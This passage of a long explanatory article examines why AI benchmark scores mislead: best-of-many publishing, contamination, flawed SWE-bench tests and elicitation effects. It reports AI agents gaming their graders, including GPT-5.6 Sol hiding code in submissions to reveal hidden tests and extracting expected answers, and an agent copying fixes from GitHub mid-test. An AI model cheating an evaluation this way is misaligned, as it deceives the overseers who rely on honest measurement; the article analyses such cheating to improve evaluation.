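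LMArena, which runs the website, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the trained model would gain as much in users' votes. It is still good evidence that training on a test's style of question can greatly raise a score without a similar improvement elsewhere.

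### Publishing the best of many results

Developers also choose which results to publish. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), most scores for frontier models come from the companies that built them, and independent checks arrive weeks to months after release.

Publishing only the best of several results overstates a model even if each result is accurate on average. Suppose a company tests *N* equally good variants of a model, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error *s*. The expected value of the highest score is

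true score + c × s

where *c* depends on the number of variants. It is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. On a test of 200 questions, a model that gets 70% right has a standard error of 3.2 points, so publishing the best of ten variants would overstate it by about 5 points.

Chatbot Arena uses a statistical model to turn users' votes into ratings. Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many model variants there privately and publish the rating of only one. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4.

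To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two variants of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that any company may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It also said that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the difference in their ratings is noise. That is true, but noise is enough to cause the bias if a company can keep the higher rating and discard the lower one.

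LMArena argues more convincingly that the bias is small. Its own simulation showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. On the Arena's scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of comparisons, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead. The formula above gives a similar gain of about 14 points for the best of 50 identical copies, since the standard error is about 6 points with 3,000 votes between evenly matched models. This advantage also shrinks as users cast new votes after the model's release.

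Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a company find its best model is one purpose of a benchmark.

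Chatbot Arena ranks models by how often voters prefer their answers. If Meta chose one of 27 variants because voters preferred its answers, that variant would keep its high rating as new votes came in, even if it were no better than the others at writing software or checking a contract. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

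Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers who wrote the paper work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its own product. LMArena did promise that when a company has tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's rating will be marked as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

### Agents that exploit the grader

An agent in a test environment can sometimes find a bug in the grader or get hold of the expected answer. The grader then accepts more of the agent's failed attempts. Suppose a model correctly completes half of its tasks and the grader never rejects a correct solution. If the grader accepts 2% of the failures by accident, the model scores 51%. If the model learns to exploit the grader and that share rises to 40%, it scores 70%.

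When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

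The estimated time horizon therefore depends heavily on how METR scores the attempts that involved cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do some of those tasks properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do and gives a result far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

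The model's capability without cheating probably lies between the first and last figures, but these range from about a day and a half of skilled work to nearly seven working weeks. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might get a different result.

Even Sol's rank depends on how cheating is scored. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a score of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, Sol would be far ahead of both.

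### Whether inflated scores still rank models correctly

People who only want to know which model is better could tolerate inflated scores if the scores still ranked the models correctly. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has argued that they often do. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), and in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) he accepts that they encourage gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. But the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' text of the same title argues that rankings carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, even though scores don't.

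Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on it for almost a decade, and many worried that the models had been fitted to its test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure closely. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but models that led on the old test generally had even larger leads on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall to slightly harder images rather than repeated use of the old test.

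Another group created ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

This is good evidence that years of competition on a public test need not scramble a ranking. Whether it applies to language models depends on how much the capability gap varies between them. Since a score is actual capability plus the capability gap, the model with the higher score is really better if

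lead in score > its capability gap − the other model's capability gap

If every model's score is 12 points too high, the ranking is still correct. On ImageNet, the drops in accuracy differed by only about 3 points between models, and the better models tended to lose less. Qin and colleagues tested two coding agents on altered tasks, and these also kept their order. Kimi K3.1 Pro lost more points than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but still led by 5.5, down from 8.0.

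ERNIE had a less secure lead. It scored 5.2 points higher than the next base model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, but lost 11.6 points more than MiMo when Qin and colleagues marked leaked questions wrong. That penalty probably exaggerates the difference, but half of those 11.6 points would still have put MiMo ahead.

Contamination can vary this much because each language-model developer chooses its own training data and rarely publishes it. By contrast, researchers who competed on ImageNet mostly trained on the same published images, which did not include the test images. Hardt's argument is therefore strongest when models have similar training data, their developers had similar opportunities to tune them for the test, and the lead is large compared with the noise. It is much weaker when one model was trained on the answers, one company tested far more variants than its rivals, or one agent cheats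 more than the others.

A company can't tell from a ranking, even a correct one, whether the best model is good enough for a job, and a safety team can't tell whether a model is dangerous. METR had to judge whether Sol's ability to improve AI had reached the critical level in OpenAI's safety framework. It concluded from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, that Sol had not reached that level, because it couldn't rely on its own measurement.

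## Can one score be too high and too low at once? The case of SWE-bench

SWE-bench measures how well models repair software, and its scores contain errors in both directions. Its tests reject some correct repairs, which makes models look weaker than they are. But models have also memorized some of the original fixes during training, and the tests accept some repairs that the software's maintainers would reject, both of which make models look stronger.

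Actual capability here can mean either the share of problems that a model can repair without having seen the fix, or the share of its first attempts that a software project would accept. A single score can understate the first and overstate the second.

### From a bug report to a score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Users of these projects report faults or request features in public posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge it into the main code.

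One SWE-bench task comes from a report that Django, a toolkit for building websites, searched its database for a user even when it had received no username. The human fix added two lines, which end the login function early if the username or password is missing. The agent gets the text of the report and Django's code as it stood before the fix, then reads and edits the files to produce a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent has never seen. The tests in the first set come with the human fix, and they fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The tests in the second set pass both before and after the human fix, so a failure there means that the agent has broken something else. The agent gets credit only if its patch passes every test in both sets.

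The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Some tasks were nearly impossible because programmers had written the tests to check only their own patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that the code ignored an option called "copy". To pass, an agent had to add a warning with the exact wording the programmers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

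OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them reported a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly for unfair tests or vague descriptions. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark had probably understated what models could do.

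### Correct repairs that fail the tests

SWE-bench Verified became the standard test of coding agents. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every issue they reported.

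The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the repair. In one task, the agent had to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show each variable's data type in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentioned, so an agent that solved the problem using a function with a different name failed.

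In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features the description left out. One task came from a pull request in SymPy, a mathematics library, that had fixed three issues. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that could repair every issue as described might therefore score as low as 83.6%. A model that had memorized the original fixes could still earn all of those points, since it could reproduce the function name "get_annotation".

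The 16 points are the most a model could lose on the 82 tasks, and a typical model may lose fewer. A model can sometimes guess the right name or follow the project's conventions closely enough to pass an unfair test. It would also have failed some of the 82 under fair tests, and those failures don't understate its ability. But OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, where a model might lose more points to unfair tests. The 59.4% shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and those are the most likely to have unfair tests.

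Even so, the 82 tasks are more than Epoch AI had expected. It had earlier been confident that only 25 to 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 5% to 10%, were faulty. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

### Fixes that models had already seen

OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a new setting called "edit_only" that wasn't in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1.

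OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out details they shouldn't have known. The most striking examples came from three companies' models:

- GPT-5.2 received a fragment of the Django login issue and reproduced the exact two-line fix.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix in Astropy, an astronomy library, had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.
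- Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and a request for its text and fix. It gave details of the description, the new rule for checking usernames and the exact line numbers.

The login fix is short, and a good programmer might have written the same lines, so the word-for-word comment and the line numbers are better evidence of memorization. GPT-5 also had the correct fixes when it wrote its questions and could have leaked them, although OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this. These examples show that the models were trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks affected, so we can't tell from the examples how much contamination raised any model's score.

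In *BenchChecker* (2026), excluding the cases classed as contaminated lowered the top ten scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% of their value, which would take a score of 78% down to about 69%. The drop was over 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours, and under 10% on shorter ones. This could mean models rely more on memory when a task is hard. But the benchmark has only 45 tasks longer than an hour, so fewer than ten tasks could account for a drop of that size.

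*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) is more cautious, reporting that SWE-bench Verified is widely open to contamination but that confirmed incidents are fewer. It also questions a well-known finding that models are better at naming the file to change in SWE-bench tasks than in tasks from elsewhere. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 76% on SWE-bench tasks and 53% on the others. Some of that gap could arise because OpenAI selected tasks with clear descriptions, which make the right file easier to find.

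Later scores make it unlikely that the flawed tests still held models back much. The testing company Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026 on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which it has since archived because of saturation. That is about 485 of 500 tasks, so even if all the model's failures were among the 82 flawed tasks, it passed about 67 of them. It may have memorized the fixes or become very good at predicting what a project's programmers would want, but the score alone can't show which.

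Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose a model can repair 400 of the 500 issues without help from memory. The tests wrongly reject 40 of those repairs, and the model passes 40 of the other 100 tasks because it remembers the fixes. In the earlier grading formula, *r* is 10% and *a* is 40%. The model scores 80%, which matches its true success rate, although 80 of its 500 grades are wrong. Correcting the unfair tests without addressing memory would raise the score to 88%, eight percentage points above the true rate.

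### Passing patches that maintainers would refuse

A patch can pass every test and still be unfit for the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often this happens. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest) reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

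The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, but they weren't told which patches were human. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection partly reflects the reviewer's taste. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of tasks, the adjusted rate is 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together these figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and wrote a patch that maintainers would merge on about 23%, or 34% after adjustment.

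The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on a small sample of 47 human patches. The 95% interval for their true acceptance rate is roughly 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large even at the low end.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the original problem, so stricter standards for style explain only part of the gap. METR found a similar gap when it counted as a pass any patch that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

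METR assumed that maintainers would also refuse every patch that failed the tests, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR checked this assumption on 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where a maintainer would merge a patch that had failed. But METR hadn't chosen these patches at random, and even in a random sample of 27 issues, finding one would be compatible with a rate as high as 19% of issues. Maintainers can also refuse a patch that fixes the bug, so METR's check would miss some of the correct repairs that OpenAI was concerned about.

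The agents got one attempt each and couldn't revise their patches after a review, whereas human programmers usually can. METR says that its results don't show a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and that better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. The 24 points therefore measure how much the score overstates unrevised first attempts, not the gap against a well-elicited model. The setting may also have favoured the agents in some ways. For example, the maintainers excused missing tests, which they would normally expect a programmer to supply.

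The evidence is much less clear on whether the gap was growing. The automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted merge rates, but the standard error was 5.5, so the data are also compatible with no difference. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the automated score.

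All five models also came out before late 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes Joel Becker, one of the researchers, arguing that even large gaps close quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months. This is a reason not to assume the 24-point gap holds for current models, but it doesn't show that the gap has closed, because a new model can improve at passing tests without improving as much at writing code that maintainers want.

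### The replacement had the same problems

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Researchers at the data company Scale AI had designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder and less prone to contamination (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Its average human fix changes 107 lines across four files, compared with about 17 lines in METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers took public code only from projects whose licences discourage use in commercial products, hoping that AI developers would keep it out of their training data. They also bought private code from startups and kept it secret.

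The tasks included written requirements and the names of any functions the tests would look for, which were added to make the tests fairer. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, so a large part of the score depended on telling the agent what the tests expected.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best reported score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise came from test conditions. GPT-5 scored 23.3% with medium reasoning effort, at most 50 steps and $2 of computing per task. Deng and colleagues also report 41.8% for GPT-5 with high effort, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard lists that result among runs with no cost cap and up to 250 steps. Measured from 41.8%, the rise would be 38.5 points instead of 57.

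The speed of the rise prompted another audit, which OpenAI published in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

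Some of the broken tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, any of which can make a correct repair fail. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents considered them the main problem in 4.1%.

A model that scored 80.3% failed about 144 tasks. If 200 to 249 of the tasks were broken, it must have passed at least 56 to 105 of them, perhaps through weak tests, good guesses or knowledge of the original fix.

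*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes looked up the answer during the test. One frontier model copied fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for nearly 16 points on the full benchmark.

Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and another AI company, Reflection AI, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Their classification of the main defect in each task shows how thoroughly the two kinds of error were mixed:

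| Main defect | Likely effect on the score | Tasks repaired or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or test environment | Too low | 247 |
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | Too low | 141 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Too low | 15 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Too high | 34 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | Too high | 22 |
| Other | Unclear | 21 |

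The counts can't be converted into points, since many of the grading repairs affected only occasional runs. But some repairs made an obvious difference. Dan and colleagues looked at 18 tasks that every tested agent had failed before the instructions were corrected. After the correction, all the frontier systems solved 15 of them.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain, so the corrected benchmark can barely separate the strongest models. The score may still be too high. The new version blocks agents from looking up fixes, but the fixes were public before the models were trained, and Dan and colleagues say they can't rule out memorisation.

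OpenAI has a commercial interest in these audits, because its own products compete on the tests it was judging. METR notes that Anthropic's models had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. However, OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified, so its first audit also exposed faults in its own work. Scale AI's repairs are stronger support for the audits' findings, since the company had a strong reason to defend its benchmark.

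### What an 80% score established

In early 2026, a model with a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified had passed 400 of the 500 tasks. Its pass rate on the 418 tasks without known flaws could be anywhere from 76%, if it passed all 82 flawed tasks, to 96%, if it passed none of them. Either way, the model could usually produce a patch that passed hidden tests in a large, real project. Memorization is unlikely to explain most of the progress since 2023, because Claude 2 had probably been trained on public code from the same projects, yet it solved under 2% of the original tasks.

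Nobody knew how many of the 400 successes depended on memory, so the score did not establish that the model could repair 80% of new issues. It was also too imprecise to show recent progress, because the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% amounts to 30 tasks, about as many as the 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved.

The score was even weaker evidence that agents could close 80% of a project's issues on their own. If METR's average gap of 24.2 points applied at that level, the adjusted merge rate would be about 56%, and maintainers would merge first attempts on only about 38% of tasks. This estimate extrapolates from older models. Agents that could respond to a review would probably do better, but someone would still have to review their work.

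## How much does the result depend on how the model is tested?

The same model can get very different benchmark scores under different test conditions. GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Pro, for example, rose from 23.3% to 41.8% with more reasoning effort and looser limits. Testers can change the prompt, the reasoning setting, the tools, the harness, the number of attempts, the budget and any fine-tuning, which together make up elicitation. Actual capability here means the best a model does when well elicited, so weak elicitation lowers the score and makes the capability gap more negative.

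### Prompts, tools and reasoning effort

A prompt specifies the task and an answer format that the grader can read. Tools such as a calculator or a programming environment handle work that the model does unreliably. The reasoning setting controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such changes could improve the performance of a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. They used four benchmarks about what people believe and want, in which many questions depend on whether a character saw something change. With a plain prompt, the model's average accuracy was 0.488. The researchers then gave other models, most of them stronger, 195 sample questions with answers and asked them to write a harness for GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights never changed.

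Across 57 of these harnesses, average accuracy was 0.763. The best reached 0.912, though selecting the highest of 57 scores inflates that figure. The six harnesses that GPT-5.5 wrote averaged 0.875. By comparison, the larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 with a plain prompt, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.939 in a harness that people designed.

Most of the techniques were simple. All 57 harnesses forced answers into the right format, 95% gave each benchmark its own instructions, and 79% made the model reason step by step. But 54% also included code that worked out some answers by rule. On one benchmark, BigToM, GPT-5.5's harnesses raised accuracy from 0.503, roughly chance on its two-option questions, to 1.000. Rules could settle many of those questions, so the perfect score is poor evidence that GPT-5.4-mini can reason about beliefs. On another benchmark, MuMA-ToM, the harnesses nearly always left the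 answer to the model, and GPT-5.5's harnesses still raised accuracy from 0.469 to 0.857. Better elicitation therefore accounts for a good part of the gain. An ordinary user would probably gain less, because these harnesses were written for four known kinds of question.

More reasoning doesn't always improve a model's score. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests agents on organising scattered information into a hierarchy, ran GPT-5.6 Terra at a higher reasoning setting. The model used 12% more tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and its score changed by −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +0.7.

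### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A model has to find out how each game works, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports GPT-6 Astra's results on two harnesses. The standard harness is minimal and the same for every company's model, and it carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other harness, the provider's adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories into summaries, a step called compaction.

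| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% on the standard harness to 99.9% on the adapter, and the better run cost less. Changing the reasoning setting moved the score by up to 45 points on the standard harness but by only about 3 on the adapter. A tester who varied the reasoning setting but used only the standard harness would have concluded that Astra could reach about 63%.

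OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the likely cause five weeks earlier. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra fit the same explanation.

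*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site TNW, recounts how news reports, including the site's own, then compared scores from different harnesses. They set Astra's 99.9% on the adapter against Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia. A model that clears every level can still score below 100%, because the number of actions counts too, but the result suggests that the standard harness had understated much of what Opus 5 could do, too.

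Tools also complicate comparisons with people. In another ARC Prize trial, Astra could run its own code, and for one maze game it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where patrols would move. The human testers had neither coding tools nor a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats that trial as a measure of the model and its tools together.

### How much the model may spend

Most tests stop an agent when it reaches a limit on tokens, time or money, and count the task as failed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations, raised the limits on their hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of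 percentage points to the success rate. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so many attackers could afford it.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, tested seven models on simulated attacks against a company network and an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million brought gains of up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical ability to do it.

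A low token limit distorts time horizons in particular, because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so the limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the strongest models had an 80% time horizon on cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

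The token limit also affects how fast models seem to be improving. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, and among models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which means the horizon doubled in about five-eighths of the time. Testers who keep the old limit for consistency will underestimate newer models more than older ones.

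Larger token budgets don't help on every benchmark, though. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks outside cyber security. The gains below are averages across models.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
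| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

The gains on the two coding benchmarks were small partly because their usual limits were already generous. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model answering a medical question has little to check its answer against. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks in the table, because the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

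### How many times the model may try

Testers can also let a model attempt each task several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance that at least one succeeds, called pass@20, is therefore about 88%. A tester could report either 10% or 88% for the same model on the same task, depending on whether the model gets one attempt or 20.

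Repeated attempts help only with tasks the model can sometimes do, however, so a benchmark score of 10% wouldn't necessarily rise to 88% with twenty attempts. Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average is still 10%, but twenty attempts would solve about 99% of the first half and none of the second, or about 49% overall.

FrontierMath Erdős is a real example of both effects. The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved 2 of the 68 with one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets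 and different agent set-ups, and the total rose to 5.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300. Repeating the official test without raising its spending limit might therefore have found few or none of them, and the higher limit seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of attempts.

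One of the three, Astra's disproof of problem 1, had also come up in the official run. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra's prices weren't public at the time, so their software charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, about half of what Astra turned out to cost. At the true prices the disproof cost $405, which was over the limit, so they didn't count it. With a limit of $500, the official score would have been 3 of 68.

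The extra attempts were also expensive. Astra's five solutions cost over $220,000 in all, or about $44,000 each, compared with about $10,000 each in the official run. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems produced no solutions, so the average success rate on those problems is below about 2% per attempt. According to Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by someone by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch lists solutions by others for context and because models trained later may have seen them.

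Requiring proofs in Lean may understate what the models can do. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model could find a correct argument and use up its budget while translating it into Lean.

### Who picks the right answer

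Pass@k measures a usable capability only to the extent that a person or program can pick out the successful attempt. Lean can check which of twenty proofs is correct, a programmer can run thorough tests, and an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. A patient with twenty different diagnoses has no similar way to tell which one is right.

Suppose again that each attempt has a 10% chance of being right. The user makes up to twenty attempts and takes the first answer that a checker accepts. The checker accepts every right answer and some wrong ones.

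| Share of wrong answers accepted | Chance that the user ends up with a right answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 100% (no checking) | 10% |

In theory, even a checker that catches 95% of wrong answers loses a quarter of the benefit, because wrong answers are much more common than right ones.

*The Capability Frontier* covers 21 language models and 16 benchmarks. It compares the top model on each benchmark with what a group of models could achieve at the same cost if a perfect selector, called an oracle, chose which model's answer to use. This reduced the error rate by 54%, or by 82% when the oracle could also choose among several answers from each model. If the top model scored 80%, for example, these reductions would raise the score to about 91% and 96%.

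The 82% figure is the share of errors removed, although the study's subtitle presents it as the share of model performance that benchmarks miss. In the example, the benchmark would have missed 16 points. The study corrects for the upward bias of taking the best of several noisy results, but that doesn't give users a way to select the best result without the answer key. Selecting with the answer key can also make weak models look strong on multiple-choice questions, because twenty random guesses among four options include the right one 99.7% of the time.

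A company could get some of the oracle's gain in practice by learning which model to use for each kind of request, since different models are good at different things. The size of that gain depends on the task. In *InfoOrgBench*, using the reference answer to choose the best of three runs added 4.5 points. Combining the runs without the answer lowered the score by 0.2 points with consensus and raised it by 0.5 with majority vote.

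McFadyen and colleagues found a similar difference when they let models submit repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without that feedback. Even the 9.3-point gain is inflated, because the scoring gave credit if any submission was correct. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, results fell on most of the benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it, and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, having a language model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so the gains from repeated attempts are at least partly real even on tasks where answers can't be checked.

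### Fine-tuning

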